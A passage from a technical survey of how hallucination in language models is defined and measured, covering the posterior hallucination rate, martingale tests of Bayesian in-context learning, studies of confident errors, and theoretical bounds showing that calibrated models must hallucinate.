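The extended prompt stands in for a mechanism. If the original examples are ambiguous, the imagined examples will resolve the ambiguity differently from run to run, and answers from the original prompt will often look improbable under the extended one. If the original examples make the task clear, the imagined ones will mostly agree with them, and few answers will fall below the threshold.

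The justification is a theorem that Joseph Doob published in 1949. Suppose someone draws a mechanism at random and lets it generate examples without end. Under general conditions, the posterior average of any quantity that depends on the mechanism converges, with probability 1, to its value for that mechanism. An endless series of examples therefore determines the quantity's value just as the mechanism does. Jesson and colleagues use this to prove that replacing each mechanism in the formula with an endless series of examples from the posterior predictive does not change the PHR.

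Coin flips illustrate the theorem. After three heads in a row, the posterior predictive probability of heads is 0.8. A program can draw the next flip with that probability, update the forecast as if the flip were real, and repeat. The share of heads eventually settles at a different value in each run. Over many runs, these values follow the posterior for the coin's bias, even though the program only forecasts one flip at a time.

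Aswadi, Ma and Wei (2026) tried this in *What does a Bayes-filtered transformer believe?* with a small network trained only on simulated coin flips. They gave it a sequence of 5 heads and 27 tails and sampled many continuations. The shares of heads in the continuations closely matched the posterior that Bayes' rule gives for those 32 flips.

Real programs can generate only a finite number of examples, which can distort the estimate. In the two-mechanism example, suppose that every question has the same two possible answers and that the program generates two examples in each run.

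| Imagined answers | Probability | Likely set under the extended prompt | Share of new answers outside it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and A | 0.672 | A only | 0.308 |
| One of each | 0.039 | A and B | 0 |
| B and B | 0.288 | B only | 0.692 |

The weighted average is about 0.41, close to the correct 0.423. With a single imagined example, the estimate would be only 0.21. When that example is B, mechanism 1 still has a posterior probability of about 5 per cent, which is just enough to keep A in the likely set, so the program finds no hallucinations in those runs.

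Jesson and colleagues list three approximations: stopping early, estimating the averages and thresholds from random samples, and assuming that the model's distribution matches the posterior predictive. More computation cannot remove the error from this last assumption.

The method needs only generated text and its log probabilities. Unlike semantic entropy, another way to measure uncertainty, it doesn't need an additional model to judge whether two answers mean the same thing. But it takes a lot of computation. With the settings used in the language experiments (five imagined examples, M = 10 and K = 50), a single question requires 50 imagined examples and 1,000 answers.

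### Experiments on regression

Jesson and colleagues first tested the estimator on data from a mechanism they knew. They generated thousands of random curves, sampled noisy points from each, and trained a network with an architecture close to Llama 2's to predict the next point from the previous ones. For a new curve, they could calculate the true hallucination rate by checking how often the network's predictions fell outside the curve's real 95 per cent interval.

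The PHR followed the true rate closely when the prompt contained few points. With two points, at x = 0 and x = 1, both rates were lower near those values and higher elsewhere. Both fell as the number of points grew. But the PHR tended to underestimate the true rate, especially in long contexts, where it also became a poorer predictor. Setting ε to 0.1 for the PHR while keeping it at 0.05 for the true rate improved the predictions in long contexts, though this correction was made after the fact.

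Jesson and colleagues suggest two reasons for the underestimate. The network may not have matched the ideal posterior predictive, perhaps because its predictions depended on the order of the points. They also argue that some bias is to be expected because the PHR and the true rate are different quantities.

That second argument explains scatter better than bias. In the two-mechanism example, the true rate is either 0.308 or 0.692, so the PHR of 0.423 is wrong every time. But mechanism 1 is the real one for 70 per cent of such prompts, so over many prompts the true rates average 0.423, the same as the PHR. The averages also match for any perfect Bayesian predictor whose test problems come from its own prior. The test curves came from the same random process as the training curves, so a consistent shortfall points to a mismatch between the network and the ideal, or to the finite sampling. Jesson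 and colleagues consider the sampling an unlikely cause because changing M, K and N did not remove the pattern.

They also checked the network's estimates on straight lines and cubic curves, for which they could calculate the correct PHR with almost no approximation, and the estimates came close. They take this as support for their second explanation, but it is also possible that a network learns lines and cubics more accurately than it learns random curves.

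### Experiments on language

The language experiments used six classification datasets, with 2 to 32 examples in each prompt. The mechanism that generated this data is unknown, so Jesson and colleagues compared the PHR with two substitutes. One was the ordinary error rate, the share of sampled labels that differed from the correct one. The other, the model hallucination rate, used additional real examples in place of model-generated ones. It measures how often the model's answers are improbable under the same model when it is given more examples of the task.

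At ε = 0.05, the PHR of Llama-2-7B matched the model hallucination rate on all six datasets. At ε = 0.75, it matched the error rate less closely. Jesson and colleagues repeated the error-rate comparison with Gemma-2-9B, an open-weight model from Google.

| Task | PHR matched the error rate of Llama-2-7B | PHR matched the error rate of Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|
| Is a phrase from a film review positive or negative? | Yes | Yes |
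| Is a sentence about a film subjective or objective? | Yes | Yes |
| What is the topic of a news story? | Yes | Yes |
| Do two medical questions mean the same? | No | Yes |
| Does one sentence follow from another? | No | Yes |
| Does a sentence still follow after a pronoun is replaced? | No | No |

On the three tasks where the PHR failed for Llama-2-7B, the model did little better than guessing. Jesson and colleagues conclude that the model had not learnt a good approximation to the posterior predictive for those tasks, and that the PHR cannot be expected to work without one.

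A model can have a hallucination rate of 0 and still be wrong half the time. Suppose it gives two labels equal probability however many examples it sees. At ε = 0.05, both labels belong to every likely set, so the PHR and the model hallucination rate are both 0. Agreement between these two rates therefore shows that the model's generated examples are a good substitute for real ones, but not that its answers are correct.

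Gemma-2-9B was also close to guessing on the medical questions, and Jesson and colleagues were surprised that its PHR matched its error rate. The match may be a coincidence. If one of two labels is slightly more likely under the extended prompt, the other counts as a hallucination at ε = 0.75, and the model produces it about half the time under the original prompt. The PHR is then near 50 per cent, which is also the error rate of a model that guesses.

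Both models are far weaker than 2026 models, which would probably not have to guess on these tasks. The limitation would still apply to any task a current model cannot do.

### Missing examples and missing ability

Jesson and colleagues acknowledge this limit, which they describe as a difference between two kinds of epistemic uncertainty. If a model can integrate but is uncertain which format the user wants, more examples would resolve the uncertainty. More examples might not help at all if the model has never learnt calculus, in which case it might answer an integration question with "Dua Lipa". The researchers designed the PHR to estimate hallucinations caused by too few examples, and left for later work those caused by a lack of ability.

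Three of them took up that problem within months in *Can Generative AI Solve Your In-Context Learning Problem?* (Jesson, Beltran-Velez and Blei, 2024), asking whether a model suits a task at all. They list the PHR among methods that use uncertainty to predict hallucinations without establishing when that uncertainty is trustworthy.

Their test also relies on imagined examples. The evaluator holds back some real examples, and the model extends the prompt as before. The model then generates whole datasets from the extended prompt, and the program scores each dataset, along with the held-back examples, by how surprising it is under that prompt. The p-value is the share of generated datasets that are at least as surprising as the held-back examples. A very small value means that the real examples are unlike what the model would generate for the task, so the evaluator should distrust the other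 estimates, including the PHR.

This test should catch a model that is confident and wrong, but it may not catch one whose probabilities show that it is guessing. If the score covered only the labels, every sequence of labels would be equally likely under a model that gave two labels equal probability, so the real labels would pass. Jesson, Beltran-Velez and Blei define a score that also covers the questions, which gives the test more information.

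### The case for a Bayesian reading

All of this assumes that in-context learning is at least approximately Bayesian. The best-known argument for that view comes from *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (Xie, Liang and colleagues, 2021). One of its examples is a prompt that states the nationalities of Albert Einstein and Mahatma Gandhi and ends with "Marie Curie was". GPT-3 gave "Polish" the highest probability, although nobody had trained it specifically to learn from examples.

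Xie and colleagues base their explanation on patterns in ordinary documents, which they call concepts. A short biography, for example, tends to go from a name to a nationality to an occupation, and a model that recognizes this pattern early will predict the rest better. Training rewards the model for inferring the concept behind each document, and the same skill lets it infer what the examples in a prompt have in common. The prediction is then the posterior predictive, with concepts in the role of mechanisms.

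Xie and colleagues proved a version of this for a simplified world in which every document comes from a hidden Markov model, a process whose unseen state changes from token to token and determines what appears. Prompts make the proof harder because they contain transitions that are odd in normal text, such as a jump from "German" to "Mahatma Gandhi", which wouldn't occur in a biography. The proof shows that if each example contains more evidence for the right concept than the odd transitions contribute in noise, the weight of every other concept shrinks exponentially with the number of examples.

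The proof assumes that the model fits its training distribution exactly and that the concept behind the prompt is among those in the training data. It shows only that the most probable answer becomes the best possible one as examples accumulate. This is not enough for the PHR, which depends on the probabilities of all the answers and on how the model would continue the series of examples.

### Martingale tests

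Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, looked for a consequence of Bayesian prediction that they could test directly. They settled on the martingale property, which requires that imagined data leave a forecast unchanged on average. After three heads, an imagined fourth flip raises the Bayesian forecast from 0.8 to 5/6 if it is heads and lowers it to 4/6 if it is tails. The average is 0.8 × 5/6 + 0.2 × 4/6, which is 0.8 again. In general, for every k ≥ 1,

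p(next observation | data) = p(k-th observation from now | data).

If the average moves, the model's predictions have changed because of data that the model itself generated. Falck and colleagues call this an "introspective hallucination". It is a hallucination only in the distributional sense, because no single generated flip is false or even improbable.

The martingale property follows from exchangeability, meaning that the order of the observations doesn't affect their joint probability. A theorem by Bruno de Finetti shows that, under mild conditions, an exchangeable sequence behaves exactly as if someone had drawn a mechanism and then generated independent observations from it. A model that fails the martingale test cannot be exchangeable, so it cannot be doing Bayesian inference about a fixed mechanism.

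Falck and colleagues give the example of a half-finished drug trial. A company might have a language model generate data for the remaining 50 patients to decide whether to continue. If the model's predictions drift as it generates the data, the decision could depend on the order in which it generates the patients.

Falck and colleagues tested Llama 2, Mistral and several GPT models on simulated data. Given 50 coin flips, most models passed when they generated 25 more, with GPT-4 as the main exception. The models failed more often when they generated 100 more. With normally distributed numbers, every model except GPT-3.5 clearly failed even on short continuations. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 also failed on a task that described symptoms and diseases in words. Falck and colleagues conclude that these results falsify the hypothesis that in-context learning is Bayesian.

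Jesson and colleagues reply that these tests are strict and that the Bayesian view can be useful without being exactly true. This is a reasonable defence of an estimator, which can be judged by its results. But it means the PHR has no guarantee for a given model and task until someone has checked it there.

### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

Later work has mostly examined how far models depart from the Bayesian ideal. Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, accept that no model whose predictions change with the order of the examples can be an exact posterior predictive. They measure the departure in bits, as the additional length of a message that encodes the data using the model's forecasts instead of the Bayesian ones. A fair coin flip takes 1 bit to encode. Chlon and colleagues mixed a small uniform component into the forecasts of two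 Qwen2.5 models, and after 256 flips the additional length was 0.020 bits per flip for the smaller model and 0.011 for the larger. The models' forecasts were also closer to the Bayesian ones than to the raw frequencies, most clearly when there were few examples.

The fit was worse for numbers on a noisy line. After 100 examples, the smaller model's excess loss over the Bayesian forecasts was still 0.13 bits per prediction with one input variable and 0.32 with two. These results are more favourable than those of the coin-flip experiments by Samanta and colleagues, but the PHR requires more than a good forecast of the next observation, because errors add up over a series of imagined examples. An excess of 0.02 bits per flip would total 2 bits over 100 imagined flips, making a typical series about four times as probable under the Bayesian forecasts as under the model's.

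Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *From Drift to Coherence*, applied the martingale test to multiple-choice questions. They had two open models of 7 and 8 billion parameters answer the same question repeatedly, with all the previous answers in view. The probabilities drifted over roughly the first five answers and then stabilized. *Position* (2025), which argues for using networks trained on simulated data for Bayesian prediction, describes a similar pattern in which such networks violate the martingale property slightly in the first few steps and not after that. On coin flips, however, Falck and colleagues found more trouble in long continuations than in short ones, so there is no generally safe length.

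Repeated answering could stabilize a model's probabilities while making its answers less accurate. On a set of common-sense questions, Llama-3.1-8B was right 78 per cent of the time when asked once, but the answers it settled on after repeated answering were right only 50 per cent of the time. Accuracy returned to 78 per cent when Kim, Lee and colleagues started the series with five answers that the model had given independently. They stress that the martingale property is necessary for Bayesian inference but does not make a model calibrated, and that their method stabilizes false beliefs as readily as true ones.

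Aswadi and colleagues studied small networks for which they had chosen the prior, so they could check the posterior recovered from imagined continuations. On prompts that resembled the training data, the recovered posterior was correct for coin-like draws, regression and simple Markov chains. On unfamiliar regression prompts, it matched neither of the two candidates they considered. They could not tell whether the network had departed from both candidates or the method had stopped working, and they say nobody knows whether the method transfers to large language models.

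Their experiments also show how much "what the context implies" depends on training. A network trained on only eight regression tasks behaved as if no others were possible, although the experimenters had drawn those eight from a much broader family. Two models could therefore have different PHRs for the same prompt, and each could be correct relative to its own prior.

The Bayesian reading remains a common working assumption. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) extends it to large models in practical settings. *TabMosaic* (2026) applies it to tables, where it has a firmer basis than it does for chatbots, whose training text does not come from a prior that anyone wrote down. The designers generate the training tables from a prior of their own, and a network that minimizes its prediction error on them approximates the posterior predictive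 for that prior.

The hardest practical choice in using the PHR on such a model is how many examples to generate. Falck and colleagues point out that even rare lapses accumulate. If a model has a 1 per cent chance of a lapse at each step, the chance of at least one is about 5 per cent over five steps and 63 per cent over 100. But five examples may not be enough to identify the mechanism. If one mechanism produces answer A 60 per cent of the time and another 40 per cent, three As and two Bs favour the first by odds of only 3 to 2. Jesson and colleagues tried both five and ten generated examples on the film-review phrases with Llama-2-7B. The average gap between the PHR and the error rate was 4.1 percentage points with five and 4.5 with ten, a difference too small to show which number is better.

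## Cases where the definitions disagree

Output-level and posterior definitions agree that a model hallucinates when it makes up a wrong birthday and expresses no doubt about it. The answer is both false and unlikely under whatever process supplies people's real birthdays. The definitions disagree about falsehoods that the model's training or prompt supports. Neither kind counts a correct guess as a hallucination, but the PHR measures how likely such a guess was to be one.

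The table below applies three definitions to six responses, of which only the hedged birthday answer expresses doubt. Jesson and colleagues wrote their definition for prompts with worked examples. To extend it to ordinary questions, we assume that the possible mechanisms are the ways of answering that the model learned in training and that the prompt does not rule out. The PHR is for ε = 0.05.

| Response | False output | Confident falsehood | Posterior definition |
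|---|---|---|---|
| A misconception found throughout the training data | Yes | Yes | No (PHR 0.02) |
| A wrong date copied from the user's document | Yes, if the world takes precedence over the document | Yes, on the same condition | No (PHR near 0) |
| The name of a chief executive who has since left | Yes | Yes | No (PHR near 0) |
| A guessed birthday that happens to be right | No | No | Not this answer, but the PHR is 0.997 |
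| A guessed birthday that is wrong, with "perhaps" in front | Yes | No | Yes (PHR 0.997) |
| One of Italy's 20 regions, when any would do | No | No | No (PHR 0) |

### Well-supported falsehoods

Suppose 98 per cent of the training documents that address some question make the same mistake, the other 2 per cent are correct, and the model has learned to answer in the same proportions. At ε = 0.05, the likely set contains only the mistake, so under the posterior definition only the model's correct answers are hallucinations.

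A different prompt can change this verdict. If the prompt includes several answers from a careful reference work, and the training data contained such works, the posterior shifts towards a mechanism that avoids popular mistakes. A model that still made the mistake would then be hallucinating. But if every training document contains the mistake, no mechanism with any weight gives the right answer. Even if a fact-checker wrote the examples in the prompt, so that the true hallucination rate was close to 1, the PHR would stay near 0 because the model never learned the fact-checker's mechanism.

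The definitions can also disagree when the prompt contains a false statement. If a user pastes in a report that dates the first Moon landing to 1968 and asks for the year, "1968" is the likely answer for any mechanism that answers from the document, so "1969" would be the hallucination under a distribution-level definition. Under an output-level definition, which answer counts as a hallucination depends on what Liu and colleagues call the conflict policy.

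In one of Liu and colleagues' examples, the prompt contains both a false statement and its correction. The user writes that Freedonia lies on the east coast above New York and asks for its capital, but a retrieved encyclopedia article describes Freedonia as a fictional country from a Marx Brothers film. The model replies that the capital is Freedstadt, on the eastern coast, and that the country has two million people. Liu and colleagues give the article precedence and mark the capital and its location false and the population unknown. The posterior hallucination rate (PHR) depends instead on how probable the context makes each way of answering, playing along with the user or following the article. If the two were equally probable, and neither ever produced the other's answers, the PHR would be about 0.5.

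The example of the departed chief executive shows that a reference world also needs a date. All the text the model learned from names the old executive, so the PHR is near 0, although the answer became false when a new one took over. A model can avoid this problem by dating its claim. "In early 2026 the chief executive was …" can stay true after the change, in which case it isn't a hallucination under any of the three definitions.

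### Does a lucky guess count?

A model with no information about someone's birthday might spread its probability evenly over 365 dates, each corresponding to a mechanism that always gives that date. Whichever mechanism is real, the other 364 dates fall outside its likely set, so the PHR is 364/365, or about 0.997. If the model happens to name the right date, that answer is inside the likely set, so the posterior definition doesn't count it as a hallucination, even though the PHR shows that the model was almost certain to hallucinate.

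*Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (Yona, Geva and Matias, 2026) proposes a standard that the lucky guess fails. Under this standard, called faithful uncertainty, a model's wording should reflect how likely it is to contradict itself if asked again. A model that answers "3 March" without hedging, but would probably name another date next time, is unfaithful even if the date is correct. But the paper reserves "hallucination" for confident errors, so the lucky guess isn't one.

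This division seems sensible because the user has received a correct birthday and suffered no harm, while an evaluator who takes the answer as evidence of knowledge will overrate the model. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tests how well models judge their own reliability. It contains 50 multiple-choice questions that are practically unanswerable, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on 1 April 2026. The paper reports that a human volunteer with internet access and a minute per question got 28 per cent right, about what blind guessing among four options would achieve. An accuracy score gives full credit for those answers. Yona and colleagues raise the same concern about agents, systems in which a model searches and acts over many steps, because tests of the final answer can reward agents that reach it by luck.

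### Twenty good answers

Asked to name any region of Italy, a well-informed model might choose evenly among all 20. The entropy of its answers is ln 20, about 3.0 nats (4.3 bits), all of it aleatoric, and the PHR is 0 at any ε. But if the answer key lists only Tuscany, an evaluator who requires a match will mark 95 per cent of the answers wrong and give full marks to a model that had learned only about Tuscany.

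An evaluator can't tell from the entropy alone which situation applies. A model that has narrowed someone's birthday down to 20 equally likely dates also has an entropy of 3.0, but its PHR is 0.95, and 95 per cent of its answers are false.

Matching against one reference answer works better for trivia. *HACK* (Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues, 2025) counts any answer that differs from the reference as a hallucination. In a manual check of 40 such answers, only one was essentially correct.

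### How often models are wrong with high certainty

Supported falsehoods matter in practice only if models sometimes concentrate their probability on a wrong answer. In *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025) tested whether models can be both wrong and certain about questions they are able to answer. They started with trivia questions that a model answered correctly six times out of six, once with greedy decoding and five times at temperature 0.5. They then put the same questions in new prompts. One imitated a child who wanted help with a school project. Another, with deliberate spelling mistakes, described a student called Bob who only needed to pass a test.

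Some of the answers were now wrong. The researchers measured the model's certainty in three ways: the probability of the answer's first token, the gap between that probability and the next most likely token's, and semantic entropy, which reflects how much the model's answers differ in meaning when it is asked the same question repeatedly. They set the threshold for "certain" where it best separated right answers from wrong ones. Between 10 and 40 per cent of the wrong answers still counted as certain, depending on the model, the questions and the measure.

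Instruction training raised the probabilities that Mistral-7B gave to its wrong answers. About a fifth of the basic version's errors had a first-token probability of 0.5 or more with the child's prompt, while about a fifth of the instruction-trained version's errors had 0.9 or more. High-certainty errors also overlapped between prompts more than randomly chosen errors did. For Llama-3.1-8B on one set of questions, the overlap was 27 per cent, against 4 per cent for randomly chosen errors.

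These percentages leave out questions that the model could never answer, and errors on the remaining questions were fairly rare. In *HACK*, Simhi and colleagues used more ordinary prompts, such as a request for a clear and accurate answer. Three models then gave wrong answers to 4 to 11 per cent of the questions they had previously answered correctly every time, and 9 to 43 per cent of these errors were high-certainty. Multiplying the two ranges gives a very rough estimate that high-certainty errors occur on 0.3 to 5 per cent of the questions a model can answer. Even a request for truthfulness could cause an error, as when one changed Llama-3.1-8B's answer for Greenland's national animal from the polar bear to the Arctic fox.

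Both studies exclude misconceptions, because a model that has learned the wrong answer never passes the initial test. *Delusions of Large Language Models* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) includes them. It defines a delusion as a wrong answer in which the model is more confident than it is, on average, in its right answers. This threshold isn't especially high, since many right answers fall below it too. On one set of trivia questions, 26 per cent of Llama-3.1-8B's errors were delusions when the researchers measured confidence by token probability, 20 per cent when they used agreement among repeated answers, and 62 to 69 per cent when they asked the model how confident it was.

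The larger Llama-3.3-70B got 17 per cent of its answers wrong, compared with 29 per cent for the smaller model. But a larger share of its errors were delusions, 32 per cent by token probability and 53 per cent by agreement. In experiments with artificial training data, Xu and colleagues also found that delusions became more common as false statements became more frequent and more consistent with one another, as one would expect if popular misconceptions produce confident errors.

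Newer models vary widely in how closely their confidence matches their accuracy. Sánchez (2026), in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, gave several leading models 102 questions about charts and tables. Gemini 3.1 Pro was right 84 per cent of the time, but its stated confidence averaged 97.8 per cent. Since confidence cannot exceed 100 per cent, its confidence in its wrong answers must have averaged at least 86 per cent. Fable 5 was underconfident, with 97 per cent of its answers right and an average confidence of 89 per cent.

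*Frontier models need only one text* (2026) covers even newer models on a different task, naming the author of a text. Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 named the wrong person with a stated confidence of 80 per cent or more in only 0.3 and 0.4 per cent of their answers, respectively. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash did so in 5.1 per cent of its answers, about as often as it was right.

### The argument from a single process

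Some writers object to using falsehood as the criterion. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy said in 2023 that hallucination is, in a sense, all language models do, and that people use the word only when the result is wrong. The philosophers Michael Townsen Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater reached a related conclusion in *ChatGPT is Bullshit* (2024), which uses "bullshit" in Harry Frankfurt's sense of speech that is indifferent to the truth. In their view, "hallucination" wrongly suggests that the model normally perceives the world and occasionally misperceives it.

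The argument is roughly that a model produces every answer by scoring tokens and choosing among them, without comparing the answer with the world at any step, so true and false answers come from the same process. If "hallucination" is to name a malfunction, it should refer to something that went differently inside the system, and a false answer doesn't require any such difference. A model that guesses a birthday makes the same kind of draw whether the guess is right or wrong. Similarly, a model can keep naming the same chief executive with the same probability, and its answer will become false when the company's board replaces that person.

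The internal workings of models provide some evidence for this. Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, had LLaMA-3-8B complete 12,293 factual sentences. They blocked the flow of information from the subject's name to the point where the model produces its answer, and measured how much the model's probabilities changed. They classed an error as "associated" if the probabilities changed more than they did for the average correct answer, meaning that the model had relied on something it had learned about the subject. For example, "Barack Obama" and "Chicago" often occur together in training text, which can lead a model to say that Obama was born in Chicago.

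The network processed associated errors in much the same way as correct answers, and existing detectors were poor at separating the two. Cheang and colleagues measured detection by AUROC, the chance that a detector gives a randomly chosen error a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen correct answer. Random guessing would score 0.5, and the detectors scored between 0.48 and 0.69.

But 84 per cent of the errors were not associated, and the same detectors scored between 0.86 and 0.93 on those. The single-process argument therefore fits a minority of these errors well and the majority poorly. Associated errors may make up a larger share in everyday use, where people ask more about well-known subjects. They were 29 per cent of errors in the group of subjects with the most Wikipedia readers.

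The argument's weak step is inferring "no internal difference" from "the same procedure". A weather service uses one procedure for all its forecasts, yet a 90 per cent forecast of rain is more reliable than a 60 per cent one. Models also contain usable information about their own reliability. Yona and colleagues found that, on realistic factual questions, published methods that use a model's confidence to separate right from wrong answers mostly have an AUROC between 0.70 and 0.85, which is useful but far from perfect.

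Some models can also put this information into words. ffrench-Constant and colleagues scored 15 models by the average squared difference between the stated probability of being right and the outcome, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower scores are better, and someone who guessed among four options and always stated 25 per cent would score 0.1875. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview was right 82.7 per cent of the time, so it would have scored 0.143 by stating that figure for every answer. It scored 0.103, so its stated confidence helped to distinguish right answers from wrong ones. But five of the 15 models did worse than the guesser, so a user cannot assume that a given model's stated confidence is informative.

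Another reply is that falsehoods harm people whatever produced them. Karpathy accepted part of this. He distinguished the underlying model from the assistant that a company builds on it, and agreed that the assistant has a hallucination problem that needs fixing. Sánchez gave six leading models the role of a financial analyst looking for answers in a folder full of irrelevant documents, and they got 20 to 33 per cent of the questions wrong. The person who signs the resulting report is responsible for those errors, even if the model worked in its usual way.

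The single-process argument is a good reason not to treat false answers as evidence of an internal fault, but it doesn't justify leaving them uncounted.

### Choosing or combining definitions

People who act on a model's answers, or who compare products for those who do, mainly need to know how often the answers are false. A developer can't tell from this rate what to repair. A misconception calls for better training data, and an outdated fact calls for access to newer sources, but neither would help much with a model that guesses.

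Counting only confident falsehoods makes sense when the question is whether users can tell which answers to check. Yona and colleagues favour this definition because a model can then offer an uncertain answer as a hypothesis instead of withholding it. The remaining errors, made when the model is sincerely confident, are "honest mistakes" that only more knowledge can remove. A developer could reduce the hallucination rate to zero by putting "perhaps" in front of every answer, so Yona and colleagues require each hedge to reflect the model's uncertainty about that particular answer.

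The posterior definition suits someone who wants to know whether a prompt contains enough examples. It does not depend on whether outputs are true, which is an advantage here. If a company sorts its emails by a private scheme, for example, there may be no outside fact about which label is correct, only a rule that the examples convey more or less clearly.

One could also require a hallucination to be both false and unsupported, and treat an answer as unsupported when the PHR for its prompt is high. Only the wrong birthday in the table would then be a hallucination. This definition is close to the popular idea of a model making things up. It also fits Kalai and colleagues' comparison to students who guess at hard exam questions, since a student who learned the wrong date from a textbook is not guessing.

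The combined definition would help a developer who wants to isolate guessing, but it understates how often users receive false answers. Suppose that 100 of a model's 1,000 answers are false, of which 60 are guesses, 30 repeat popular mistakes and 10 are out of date. The combined definition counts only the 60 guesses, so it gives a rate of 6 per cent, although 10 per cent of the answers are false.

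The measure of support also comes from the model itself. When a model gives a wrong answer with high certainty to a question it can usually answer, the further examples it generates may well agree with the error. The estimated PHR would then be low, and the error would not count as a hallucination. Yet such an error looks more like a malfunction than most errors do, because the model answers correctly when asked the question in another form.

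"Lack of support" is also ambiguous when a model gives some support to both the correct answer and a false one, because an evaluator would need a threshold to decide whether the false one counts as unsupported. *Hallucination as Commitment Failure* (2026) reports that, in instruction-trained Qwen and Llama models, 16 to 47 per cent of hallucinations occurred when the correct answer already had substantial probability at the moment the model committed to a wrong one, and that this share rose with model size.

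Recording falsehood and support as separate labels is safer, because an evaluator can calculate the combined rate from the two but cannot recover either from the combined rate.

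## Whether a well-trained model must hallucinate

Researchers have proved that language models must hallucinate and that training can make hallucinations arbitrarily rare. These results are compatible because they use different definitions of hallucination and different assumptions about training data, memory and the questions users ask. Most assume perfect training data or perfect predictions, so the errors they describe would persist even without the usual faults of real systems.

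### Claims the source can produce

Kalai and Vempala (2024), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, imagine a source that produces documents at random, each containing at most one claim. A claim is a fact if the source has any chance of producing it, and a hallucination otherwise. This is a support definition, named after a distribution's support, the set of outcomes with positive probability.

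The definition does not refer to truth. Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, give the example of a model trained on Wikipedia text, which hallucinates exactly when it produces statements absent from Wikipedia. Kalai and Vempala assume that the source contains no errors, so every fact in their sense is true. But a true claim that would never appear in the source still counts as a hallucination.

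"Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate" focuses on arbitrary claims, such as that Alexa Wilkins had a tuna sandwich at Salumeria last Tuesday. Nobody could work this out from knowing what other people ate, whereas anyone who knows the rules of arithmetic can check that 17 is less than 252,395.

The missing mass is the probability that the source's next claim is not in the training data. Nobody can observe it directly, but a method that goes back to Alan Turing estimates it as the share of training claims that occur exactly once. This works because, if one claim is removed at random from the data, it will be absent from the rest if and only if it occurred once. So if 200 of 1,000 posts about lunch describe a meal that no other post mentions, about 20 per cent of future posts will describe meals that are not in the data.

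Kalai and Vempala also adapt calibration to models that generate text. They group all the claims that the model gives the same probability. The model is calibrated if the total probability it gives each group equals the total the source gives that group. Suppose 1,000 unseen claims include one fact, which the source produces 1 per cent of the time. A model that cannot distinguish the fact from the other claims can give each of the 1,000 a probability of 0.00001. These probabilities add up to 1 per cent, so the model is calibrated on this group, but 99.9 per cent of the probability it gives the group is on hallucinations.

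The general result needs two further assumptions. Plausible falsehoods must greatly outnumber facts. The claims must also be regular, meaning that once the training data are known, every unseen claim is equally likely to be a fact and has the same expected probability. Let s be the share of the n training claims that occur once, ρ an upper limit on the ratio of facts to falsehoods, and m the model's miscalibration, which is 0 for a calibrated model. Then, with probability at least 1 − γ,

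hallucination rate ≥ s − m − 3ρ/γ − √(6 ln(6/γ)/n).

For example, a calibrated model might be trained on a million claims, 20 per cent of which occur only once, with a million falsehoods for every fact. At γ = 0.01, the last two terms are 0.0003 and 0.0062, so with 99 per cent confidence the model hallucinates at least 19 per cent of the time.

The bound applies separately to each type of claim. Most published articles appear in many bibliographies and indexes, so few references occur only once, and Kalai and Vempala see no statistical reason for a model to invent them. Models have invented references anyway, and Kalai and Vempala suggest that limited model capacity may be the cause. Despite the "must" in their title, they don't consider hallucination inevitable, because training after the first stage can reduce it, though it also makes the model less calibrated.

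Regularity is the least realistic assumption. Some people eat the same lunch every day, and a model that learns their habits can guess unseen lunches better than chance. Kalai and Vempala allow for this with a version of the bound in which some unseen claims can be up to r times as likely as the average. But r then multiplies the term 3ρ/γ, so the bound guarantees nothing if claims are very predictable.

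### Can a model escape by giving up calibration?

The bound leaves open whether a badly calibrated model could avoid hallucinating. Das and Srivastava answer this question using a simpler property, innovation. A model innovates if it assigns any probability to statements outside its training data, and its innovation rate is the total probability it assigns to them.

A model that hallucinates must innovate, because the training data contain only facts. The converse holds with high probability when unseen statements far outnumber facts. If there are at most k facts and U unseen statements, regularity implies that each unseen statement has the same chance of being a fact, which is at most k/U. Any unseen statement that an innovating model might produce is therefore a hallucination with probability at least 1 − k/U. With a million facts and a trillion unseen statements, an innovating model has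 at most a one-in-a-million chance of never hallucinating.

By the same reasoning, the hallucination rate, averaged over the sources that could have produced the data, is at least the innovation rate times 1 − k/U, so nearly everything new the model produces is a hallucination. Das and Srivastava also prove that, with probability at least 1 − k/U, the hallucination rate is no lower than the innovation rate divided by k + 1. A model that spreads its probability over many unseen statements will mostly produce falsehoods, and one that concentrates it on a single unseen statement has almost certainly picked a false one. The second bound is weak, since with a million facts it guarantees a hallucination rate of only about a millionth of the innovation rate.

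Miscalibration alone does not prevent hallucination. A model could move probability from some unseen statements to others, which would make it miscalibrated but no more accurate. To avoid hallucination, a model must give unseen statements no probability, for example by only repeating its training data. Such a model is miscalibrated whenever there is any missing mass.

Collecting more data can help by lowering the innovation rate, but it isn't a complete solution either. Without the assumption about equal expected probabilities, Kalai and Vempala's bound has an error term that grows with the number of training claims, so the bound guarantees nothing for a large enough corpus. Das and Srivastava's bounds don't have this term.

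These conclusions don't apply to statements a model can work out. A program that has never seen the sum 4,817 + 2,206 innovates when it correctly answers 7,023. The regularity assumption excludes such statements. Das and Srivastava add that feedback on a model's outputs might reduce hallucination even if the model still innovates.

Das and Srivastava tested the link on n-gram models, which predict each word from the few words before it. They trained the models on 2,350 short customer reviews and had human and AI judges decide whether each generated text was a review. For every judge, the share of texts judged not to be reviews closely followed the innovation rate. But deciding whether a jumble of words can pass for a review is very different from checking whether fluent claims are true, and Das and Srivastava say it is unclear whether the pattern holds for modern models.

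### Generating is harder than classifying

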